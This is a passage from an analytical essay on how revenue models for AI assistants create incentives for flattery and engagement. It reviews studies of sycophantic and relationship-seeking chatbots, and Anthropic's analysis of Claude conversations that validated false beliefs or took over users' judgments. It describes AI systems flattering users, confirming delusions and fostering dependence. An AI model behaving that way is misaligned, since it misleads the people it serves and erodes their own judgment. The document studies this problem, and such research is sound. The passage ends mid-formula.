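Now suppose the company offers both versions free and earns $0.01 from ads for each message. The number of users and the rates at which they leave stay the same. A's users send 300 messages a month, while B's users send 200 because B settles matters sooner. The totals are:

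A: 10 users × 300 messages × $0.01 × 20 months = $600

B: 8.5 users × 200 messages × $0.01 × 25 months = $425

Switching from subscriptions to ads reverses the result, even though users behave the same way. Subscription revenue depends on months of use, and B provides 212.5 compared with A's 200. Ad revenue depends on messages, and A's users send 60,000 compared with 42,500 from B's. The company still wants people to stay, since those who leave see no ads. But B would earn more than A only if it lost fewer than about 2.8 percent of its users a month, or if good help encouraged them to bring more problems and send more than 282 messages each a month. The example also leaves out the possibility that ads put users off, a delayed effect that Google measured in its experiments on ad load.

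In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) show how ad funding can weaken the link between revenue and serving users well, even when users are well informed. In their model, platforms choose how addictive to be and earn money according to the attention they receive. A more addictive platform is less worthwhile to join, but each extra minute there is more tempting once a user has joined. Users can see how addictive each platform is before they join.

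Competition has two opposing effects on how addictive platforms are. A user who can go elsewhere is harder to attract, which gives a platform a reason to become less addictive. But a platform can also become more addictive to take attention from its rivals. Ichihashi and Kim find that when attention is scarce enough, the second effect is stronger and users do better with one platform than with two. For the function they plot, a user with 0.6 units of attention gets a payoff of about 0.15 with one platform and 0.11 with two. When attention is plentiful, platforms compete to attract users, which generally makes them less addictive than a monopolist.

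Other models differ on how competition affects a company's choices. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Instagram's most profitable policy becomes more addictive because rival apps have become more addictive. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, a 2026 paper on whether to put ads in each answer, is closer to the optimistic view. It assumes that stronger outside competition never reduces the future benefit to the company of giving an answer without ads. That is reasonable if users notice the difference and prefer an ad-free rival, but the assumption is about ads, not about whether the company's answers flatter the user.

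Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms have no reason to be addictive when they charge a fixed price instead of selling attention. However, users are not always better off, because the price can offset what they gain from the better service. If users have a fixed amount of attention and there are at least two platforms, they are better off with free platforms, even though these are more addictive. A subscription may therefore encourage better help but leave subscribers worse off than a free service would.

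*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that offers AI assistant plans with different combinations of quality, ads and price. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a similar choice in February 2026, when they could avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. In the model, ads make the assistant less useful because a sponsored recommendation may suit the user less well, and people worried about privacy may withhold details the assistant needs. But a better assistant can also match ads to users more accurately, so ad revenue gives the company some reason to improve it.

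A company that sells only subscriptions may leave out people who would pay a little, because a good cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch to it. Ji and colleagues subtract this lost revenue from what a user is willing to pay for quality. If users' valuations range evenly from 0 to 1, the result is:

Value to the company = 2 × the user's valuation − 1

This is negative for the lower half of users, so the company offers them nothing useful. Ad revenue can make some of them worth serving. But the middle plans, which carry some ads, become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. That leaves subscribers to the ad-free plan with a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Some of the users who see the most ads gain, while people on the middle and ad-free plans lose.

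In this model, revenue depends on how well each plan serves its users and on how the plans differ. A moderate limit on ads can be better for users overall than a ban, which would remove the revenue that pays for some people's service. These results apply to a company without rivals, whose users know how much quality is worth to them. We can learn little from these results about flattery, which works by making bad help seem good.

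### The cost of messages and who pays for them

A company runs its model for every message, so extra use costs it money. Suppose each message in the earlier example costs half a cent to serve. The table shows the company's profit under four ways of charging. The first three rows cover a user's whole time with the product, and the last covers ten seats that an employer buys for its staff for one year.

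| Who pays | Profit from A | Profit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Users pay $20 a month | $3,700 | $4,038 |
| Advertisers pay $0.01 a message | $300 | $213 |
| Users pay $0.02 a message | $900 | $638 |
| An employer pays $20 a month per person | $2,220 | $2,280 |

Under a flat fee, the cost of serving messages raises B's lead from $250 to about $338, and B can lose up to 4.36 percent of its subscribers a month before A overtakes it. This cost also reduces the temptation to prolong conversations, because it gives the company a reason to answer a question in one message rather than five.

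However, a flat fee rewards any reduction in use, whether or not it helps the user. The company could also save money by limiting messages, shortening answers or using a cheaper model. If each message costs the company half a cent, a subscriber who sends 4,000 a month uses up the whole fee, even if every message was worth sending. The most profitable customer is one who never uses the service, such as a man who pays for Spanish practice but never opens the assistant. Ji and colleagues find that cheaper computing can lead a company to provide better service with fewer ads per user, though its total ad revenue may still rise.

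Usage-based pricing, which charges for the amount of text a model processes, again rewards sellers for extra messages. Software developers often buy access to a model this way. If users behave as they do under ads, A earns more than B. But users who pay for each message have a reason to notice the ones that add nothing. If A's users cut back from 300 messages a month to about 212 while B's users still sent 200, the two versions would earn the same. Usage-based pricing therefore works better for B when users can recognize a wasted message at once, as programmers often can, than when a flattering conversation seems worth the money until its consequences arrive.

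When an employer buys an assistant for its staff, the buyer and the users are different people. An employee who dislikes the assistant may have to keep using it, while the employer can cancel it for everyone. In the one-year example, both versions bring in $2,400, and B earns slightly more because it costs less to serve. The larger difference will come at renewal and depends on what the employer looks at. Counts of errors and finished work favour B if its help is better. A first-week staff survey favours A. So does a report on how many messages employees send, if managers take heavy use as evidence that the licence is worth paying for.

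Employers can judge an assistant better than individual subscribers can, because they can compare teams and wait a year for the results. But they may not endorse what their staff would. A trainee might want an assistant that teaches her to write a contract, while her manager wants the contract by noon. The employer renews an assistant that serves the manager well, and the trainee's considered judgment affects the seller's revenue only if the employer asks for it or loses staff by ignoring it.

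### When the assistant changes the user's judgment

The calculations so far assume that bad service eventually makes some people leave. That may not happen if using the assistant changes what people think of it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats users as static, although habits may play a major role in overuse. Ichihashi and Kim describe a version of their model in which past use raises the amount of attention a person needs to get the same satisfaction. But the user in that version foresees this before joining, and a new user of an assistant may not.

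An assistant can also change the standard by which people judge its help. The overpraised novelist who blames literary agents may trust the assistant more after each rejection. Someone who has let it write every difficult message for a year may have lost the confidence to write one herself, so she may be right if she says she couldn't manage without it.

A small change of this kind is enough to reverse the result in the subscription example. Suppose that A's praise gradually convinces some subscribers that it serves them well, and its monthly loss of subscribers falls from 5 percent to 4.7 percent. Leaving aside the cost of messages, A now earns about $4,255 and overtakes B. If its loss falls to 4 percent, the same as B's, A earns $5,000. A's help is no better than before, but the company could sincerely conclude from the drop in cancellations that it had improved, and its subscribers would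 agree.

Asking users for their considered opinion does not solve the problem, because the assistant may have shaped that opinion too. The company could look for evidence that the assistant influences less, such as a student's exam marks or security flaws in a programmer's code. It could randomly assign new users to A or B and compare these results months later, or ask people again after several weeks without the assistant. But someone still has to decide which results matter. Exam marks are a poor measure for a student who wanted to enjoy the subject, and no comparable test exists for advice about a former partner.

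Some changes of opinion are improvements. A good teacher often changes a student's idea of good teaching, and a user who resented B's questions in the first week may be glad of them by the third month. B's low rate of departure could depend on such changes. The difference between this user and the novelist is whether each would have agreed to the change in their judgment if they had known about it beforehand. A company that looks only at cancellations would count both as satisfied.

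## Experiments on whether immediate and considered judgments differ

Researchers can test whether people's opinions of an assistant's help change by asking them once, then asking again after they have had time, experience or a reason to reconsider. The value of such an experiment depends on who judges, when they judge, and how researchers obtain the more considered judgment. They can ask someone to predict that judgment, such as a counsellor who reads some advice and estimates whether it will do good in the long run. They can prompt it by telling people to choose with a different purpose in mind. Or they can observe it by asking the same people again after weeks of use, which is the only one of these methods that can reflect what happened after the advice.

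Three studies followed people for two weeks or more. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on an assistant's advice and feel better for it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to treat it as a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one.

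Other studies took their measurements in one sitting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about conflicts, and *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a donation to charity. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) looked at replies that leave more of the thinking to the user. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced advice-givers which replies would help most in the long run.

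| Study | Who judged | When | Later or considered judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, on conflicts | Users | Right after one interaction | None, only stated intentions |
| Maier and colleagues | Users | Right after one chat | None, only the donation decision |
| *LLMs as Oracles*, choice of replies | Readers of other people's questions | On reading | Prompted |
| *LLMs as Oracles*, chat histories | Users | After reviewing their past use | Observed, but about their use as a whole |
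| Luettgau and colleagues | Users | After one chat, then 2–3 weeks later | Observed |
| Kirk and colleagues | Users | Over four weeks | Observed, but each daily rating covers a new chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Users | Over three weeks | Observed, but session ratings cover new chats |
| Kumar and colleagues | Experienced advice-givers | On reading | Predicted |

### Approval right after flattering advice

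Cheng and Lee's team first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often, even when the user described deception or something illegal. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. The 49 percent figure may therefore exaggerate how much more an assistant agrees with someone than a friend would.

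That objection does not affect the team's three experiments, which compared one model's behaviour with another's. They involved 2,405 people in total and concerned conflicts with others. Cheng and colleagues found that after a single interaction with a flattering model, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. A 2025 preprint of the same title reports that they nevertheless rated the flattering model's responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. One possible cause is that the flattering model mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view.

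A company that collected only these ratings would choose the flattering model, even though it made people less willing to apologize. But the experiments do not show that anyone later regretted the advice. Participants stated their intentions soon after reading it, and the researchers did not ask them later whether they were glad they had received it. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case apologizing would have been a mistake.

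Unlike Cheng's team, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second pass over its replies removed any leftover praise. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Some of the difference that Cheng's team found may therefore come from a less agreeable model prompting people to think about the other side, rather than from flattery alone. The two studies also measured related but different outcomes, and a person can see the other side and still not want to apologize.

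Two of the five main studies by Ibrahim's team help explain why people like flattery. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. Those who got flattery felt more understood and cared for, by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and more validated, by 0.73. Both groups rated the practical advice and new perspectives they received about the same, with a difference of 0.07 that could easily be chance.

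In the other study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots: one flattering, one neutral and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

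Part of the problem may therefore be what users are asked, rather than when. Within the same minute, users can choose one assistant when asked "Which would you keep talking to?" and another when asked "Which gave the most useful advice?" A company could learn something by asking about usefulness straight away, though users might still overrate advice whose faults appear later.

### Whether the appeal lasts

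Kirk's team tested how a chatbot's appeal changes with repeated use. They asked 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model from Meta. The researchers controlled how much it tried to build a relationship with the user through behavior such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own or sharing personal details.

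To do this they used a steering vector, a direction in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Adding the vector makes a trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker:

Adjusted activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The team tested five versions of the model, from λ = −1, the coldest and most formal, to λ = +1, the warmest. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Unlike a written instruction, this adjustment is hard for a user to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

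After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was about 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the relationship-avoiding versions would have caught up after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

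The appeal of warmth faded over the month, but the difference in helpfulness ratings between warm and cool versions stayed stable. It averaged only 0.22 points, well within the range of chance. A developer who chose a version by its early engagement scores would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy it later. Helpfulness scores would give the developer little reason to prefer the warm version.

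Participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model best, more than the warmest one. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as its own model at λ = 0.28. The versions participants liked best were therefore not far from ordinary products in this respect.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, again on a 100-point scale. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose in every group, most steeply with those versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same period they felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting. They found this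 pattern in 23 percent of participants, while 45 percent came to both like and want the chatbot more. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

The trial's results matter for companies that treat return visits as a sign of usefulness. People who had used the warm versions scored nearly 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future, but they did not rate those versions as more helpful. Their emotional health was no better, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a margin of about 0.05 either way, and their social health did not differ measurably.

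Flattery kept its appeal better than warmth did. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The team chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do some harm.

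People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They already felt more understood at the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. Other session ratings stayed level or fell slightly. Over the three weeks, users either did not see through the flattery or did not hold it against the chatbot.

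People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the team had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. The comparison also does not show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The flattering chatbot did not measurably change how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them or how open they were to being wrong. The three chatbots did not differ in their effects on general mood.

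If the small decline in satisfaction is real, users may never connect it with the assistant. Someone who finds a friend less understanding than before will probably blame the friend. They could then rate the assistant as excellent a year later without knowing how it had affected them. Asking people for a considered judgment can reveal effects they recognize, but detecting the others requires a comparison group.

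The flattering chatbot also competed more with friends and family as a source of personal advice. Participants in every group still preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral one. *LLMs as Oracles* analysed messages from the same trial and found that 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering chatbot asked it to supply a judgment, decision or wording, compared with 4.4 percent for the neutral one. The figure for the challenging chatbot was 5.5 percent, so flattery is not the only style that leads people to hand over decisions.

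### What happened when people followed the advice

A developer learns more from a later judgment if the user has acted on the advice. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the model had personal information about the user, whether it aimed for specific actions, and how much its instructions stressed safety. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants returned to report what they had done.

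Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. The share was 77.7 percent when the model had personal information and 73.6 percent when it did not. People followed serious advice nearly as readily as trivial advice, and 62 percent of those with the most severe problems said they had acted on it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to look cooperative. *Tailored to you* (2026), in its review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly, so the result does not mean that people accept any advice they are given.

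At the second session, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who had not, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. Measures of wellbeing showed the same pattern. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so the researchers could not conclude that the advice caused the difference.

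Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but at the follow-up a few weeks later there was no measurable difference in how they felt. Tuning an assistant to raise users' mood at the end of a conversation would therefore reward it for steering them away from their problems.

Every participant talked with a chatbot, so the trial compared personal advice with a friendly chat rather than with no help, and it does not show that such advice is useless. Wellbeing is also a crude test of advice, because someone who books a medical appointment or decides not to leave a job may be right to do so without feeling happier three weeks later. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, although it would have caught something for fewer than 1 percent of participants.

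The immediate ratings only partly predicted what people did. Participants who said at the end of the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not clearly predict whether they followed it once the researchers controlled for their intentions. In an exploratory analysis, users were also more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery. If the link is causal, flattery both improves ratings and makes people more likely to live with the consequences of the advice.

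In a study by Maier and colleagues, participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisors.

Participants who talked with the AI rated it as more rational and more trustworthy than others rated their human advisor, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI affirmed what the participant was thinking of doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested.

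Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person, and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment moderately supports the view that AI and human advice had the same effect on donations, but only weakly supports the view that AI advice had no effect. It could have missed a true difference of several pounds.

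For a developer, the striking result is that people rated the AI much more highly than a human advisor, yet their choices did not measurably differ. That might be harmless, since people are entitled to keep their money and to enjoy a pleasant conversation about it. The experiment ended when they made their decision, so it did not measure whether they would later endorse it.

### Asking people to think again

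Waiting for consequences is slow, so some researchers try to obtain a more considered judgment right away. *LLMs as Oracles* studies "oracular" replies, which hand the user an interpretation, a decision or finished wording. For example, an oracular reply to someone unsure about doing a PhD might advise them to do it, while a less oracular one might explain what PhD programmes involve or help them work out what they want.

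The researchers trained four small open models to give less oracular replies, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. They then showed 198 people ten questions each, with the original and retrained models' replies side by side. In half the design, they asked people to choose the reply they preferred, and in the other half, to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and reach their own interpretation.

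People with the plain instruction chose the less oracular reply 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those told to think about reasoning for themselves. The instruction changed about 7 choices in 100, enough to move a narrow majority to the less oracular reply, though the second group still chose the more oracular one 47 percent of the time.

The evidence for a 53 percent majority is also thin. The researchers report a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With so small a majority, a p-value that low is possible only if the calculation treats all of the roughly 1,000 choices in that group as independent. Each person made ten of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The 7-point difference between the groups is better supported than any claim about which side of 50 percent people's preferences fall on.

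More importantly, the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, because different people received the two instructions. Participants were also reading other people's questions and saw no consequences. The instruction described the same quality that the researchers had trained into one of the replies, so the result shows only that readers can recognize that quality to some extent and choose it when asked. Users might not choose it after a month, since someone who has thought carefully about their life may still want a straight answer.

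Another part of the same work comes closer to measuring users' own considered judgment. Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude uploaded their chat histories and saw a report on how often they had asked the assistant what to think or do. The report resembles the usage summaries that Stray and colleagues proposed for recommender systems.

Before seeing the report, only 12 of the 52 users correctly named the way they used the assistant most. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked for one change they would make, 19 wanted to rely less on the assistant for judgments and decisions. Only 6 leaned toward being told what to do in future, while 22 leaned toward help with reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance.

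This suggests that people can look back on a habit with some discomfort even if each conversation seemed fine at the time. Still, the group was small and made up of volunteers, and there was no comparison group that went without the report. The report's plain-language labels may also have influenced the answers, because "Tell me what to think or do" sounds less admirable than "Help me work it out myself". Users also judged how often they had asked for decisions, not how those decisions had turned out, and a person may wish to ask less often but still be grateful for most of the answers.

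### Evidence that the judgments agree

Kumar's team had the same judges rank advice twice, once by overall effectiveness and once by likely long-term benefit. The advice responded to 50 posts from a Reddit community where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the judges ranked a top-rated human comment, another well-rated one, a reply from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5, without knowing the source of each. The judges were teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice.

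Judges placed the AI replies above the human comments in both rankings, and by a wider margin for long-term benefit. If immediate appeal had been hiding poor advice, one would expect the margin to shrink when judges thought about the future. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on most measures of quality, even though judges found it slightly more eager to please.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used AI to revise some of the replies. The rankings agreed only in part, with revised human comments first for overall effectiveness and revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. A developer choosing between them would have to decide whether effectiveness or long-term benefit mattered more.

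The two rankings were also likely to agree for reasons that have little to do with how well the advice would work. The same person gave both in one sitting, which encourages consistency, and effective advice about self-discipline is almost by definition advice that helps in the long run. The judges were predicting how the advice would affect strangers, and nobody checked whether the people who had posted got up earlier or finished their essays. The experiment is good evidence that AI advice can impress experienced readers on both counts, but weaker evidence that their predictions are right.

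Kirk's helpfulness ratings provide better support for the optimistic view because they come from users who returned day after day. Those users liked warmth at first but never rated it as more helpful, and that opinion did not change. For some purposes, then, it may be enough for a developer to ask about helpfulness separately from enjoyment and give the helpfulness rating more weight, without waiting for a later judgment.

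### How large the gap is

A general decline in enthusiasm does not mean that a company chose the wrong version of its assistant, because users may tire of every version equally. The company needs to know how much the lead of one version over another changes. If A is the version people prefer at first and B is the alternative, the gap is:

Gap = (rating of A − rating of B at first) − (rating of A − rating of B later)

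A positive gap means that the first ratings overstated A's advantage. In Kirk's trial, with the warm versions as A and the cool ones as B, the gap was about 7 points out of 100 for engagement and close to zero for helpfulness. The gap changes which version a company should release only if it is larger than A's initial lead. In Kirk's trial it was smaller, so the warm versions were still 4 points ahead after four weeks. Changing the instruction did reverse the ranking of oracular and less oracular replies, but by a narrow margin and without any time passing.

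Kirk's team also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British policy debates. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging at first but had no clear advantage over the whole month. People also rated them 4.3 points less helpful on average, and that rating fell with each session. Early impressions were therefore a worse guide to emotional conversations than to policy ones.

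None of these experiments compares immediate and later judgments of help with programming, study or office work, which are much of what people use assistants for. Most of the participants were paid volunteers in Britain or the United States, and the trials lasting several weeks used GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, both much older than the leading assistants of 2026. Averages can also hide serious consequences for a few people. Some consequences take longer than four weeks to appear; a novelist, for example, may still be waiting to hear from agents.

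In the most direct test, people with real problems would randomly receive either a pleasing reply or a more candid one, then answer the same question about how good the help was, first right away and again once they knew the result. None of these studies did all of this. Luettgau and colleagues waited for people to act, but they did not set out to compare pleasing advice with candid advice, and they asked different questions at the two sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality but did not report whether users revised their opinion of a particular piece of advice. In the goal-setting experiment where enthusiasm faded, people answered the same questions twice, but the comparison was between a chatbot and a questionnaire rather than two ways for a chatbot to respond. Records from deployed assistants, such as thumbs-up ratings of Claude, cover more people, but those people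 were not randomly assigned to different kinds of help.

A company could run the missing experiment on its own users, but it would have trouble getting answers from all of them. Luettgau's team kept about 95 percent of its participants by recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A company's users would have less reason to answer an unexpected question a month after a conversation, and those who stopped using the assistant because of bad advice may be the hardest to reach. Without their answers, the later ratings would be too high, and the gap between immediate and later ratings would look smaller for whichever version drove more of these users away.

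## Ratings and incidents in deployed assistants

A company with millions of users has some of the evidence that small experiments lack, because its records cover people who brought their own problems and acted on the answers. The largest public analysis of such records is Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. The best-documented incidents involve OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, and many users protested.

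### How the Claude study classified conversations

Sharma's team looked for three kinds of distortion. An assistant can leave a user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is spying on them. It can replace the user's moral judgment with its own, as when it declares a partner "toxic". Or it can take over an action that ought to express the user's values, such as writing a message to a parent, which the user then sends word for word.

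Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself. They compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses that control.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

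Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, making it the most common severe form. Anthropic's summary of the study gives severe rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

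These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rates a mild case as moderate still passes, and the later comparison with users' ratings depends on that distinction. After letting outside researchers use the same analysis tool, Anthropic (2026) also warned that its results depend on how a question is worded. Errors are hard to catch because, to protect privacy, nobody reads the underlying conversations.

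Users usually asked for the replies that worried the researchers. False beliefs arose mostly because Claude agreed with what a user already suspected, and seldom because it made something up. In conversations about right and wrong, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few disputed the answer. Sharma and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of these users may want to hand over certain judgments.

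### How users rated those conversations

To gauge users' opinions, the team used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. The team compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and of conversations in which distortion seemed to have occurred.

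| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| All rated conversations | 79.8 percent |
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Above the baseline |
| User had adopted false beliefs | Above the baseline |
| User had acted against their own values | Well below the baseline |
| User had adopted moral judgments at odds with their own values | Well below the baseline |

Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that might mislead them. This matches the experiments in which people rated flattering advice highly, but these users had real problems and were not paid to take part. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings alone would reward some of the conversations that might mislead users.

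The low ratings in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers often recognized that a user had acted against their values because the user said so, for example by writing "you made me do stupid things". Someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. A user who sent a message Claude had drafted and was pleased with the result would not be counted. The ratings show that people who express regret tend to rate the conversation badly, but not how often acting on an assistant's advice leads to regret.

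Timing may explain part of the high ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose, especially after May 2025, so flagged conversations come disproportionately from months when ratings were generally higher. Since the best month was about 4 points above the overall figure, timing could account for a lead of up to about 4 points, but not for ratings well below the baseline.

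The cause of the rise in flagged conversations is uncertain. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. People may also have had fewer simple failures to report as Claude got better at routine tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers found that in months when people discussed mental health more, those discussions also had higher rates of potential distortion, with a correlation of 0.92. This is consistent with users being drawn to potentially distorting replies, but both figures rose over the same 14 months, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

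All the ratings have three further limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user who approved of 40 helpful messages and disliked one bad judgment counts as satisfied. Users choose whether to leave feedback, and probably do so more often when a conversation goes very well or very badly. Users also never saw an alternative answer, so someone who liked being told that their sister was manipulative might have liked a more careful answer just as much.

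Anthropic gave three outside research groups access to aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations each in April and May 2026. Early findings from the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford link refusals and disagreement by Claude with pushback from users, and straightforward help with apparent satisfaction. A company may therefore lose some approval when its assistant replies candidly. However, Claude may also disagree more often with people who are already argumentative, so the link does not show how the same person would react to each kind of reply.

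### Users who never come to regret it

People who adopted false beliefs are the most serious problem for a company that wants to wait for users' considered opinions. In about 50 cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, users came to believe, for example, that the police were secretly watching them or that someone they loved had hidden feelings for them. They thanked Claude with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still expressed these beliefs rather than regret.

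At the rates the team found in December 2025, a million conversations would include about 480 in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and about 180 in which a user seemed to have acted against their values. Both numbers are probably too low, because they include only users who revealed during the conversation what had happened. A company that scored advice by counting how many users later regret it would find many of the 180, because those users say they are unhappy, but it would record most of the 480 as successes.

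Waiting longer would help more in some cases than in others. A user who sends an angry message to a former partner soon gets a reply and learns something from the consequences. Someone convinced that colleagues are conspiring against them may get no such correction. They can read a colleague's silence as further proof, and if they confront the colleague, a hostile reaction seems to confirm the belief.

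This does not make reflective endorsement a bad target, because reflective endorsement requires an informed user, and someone who still believes something false is uninformed even if they give their rating later. To get closer to the target, a company would have to check the facts itself or show them to the user before asking for a rating. It can do that for a claim about vaccines, but the most common subject of distortion was what another person was thinking or feeling, which the company can't look up. Often the best it can do is check whether the assistant claimed in the conversation to know something it couldn't have known.

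### Testing a preference model

Companies rarely train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a user making a doubtful claim or asking what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to validate users and give them firm orders, then wrote ten responses to each. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often produced distorting responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of these without those instructions, and Opus judged which ones supported a distortion.

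The test works by selection. The researchers take N responses to a prompt and keep the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result. If p is the share of responses that support a distortion, three simple kinds of preference model would choose such a response with these probabilities:

Ignores distortion: p

Always avoids it if possible: p^N

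Always prefers it if possible: 1 − (1 − p)^N

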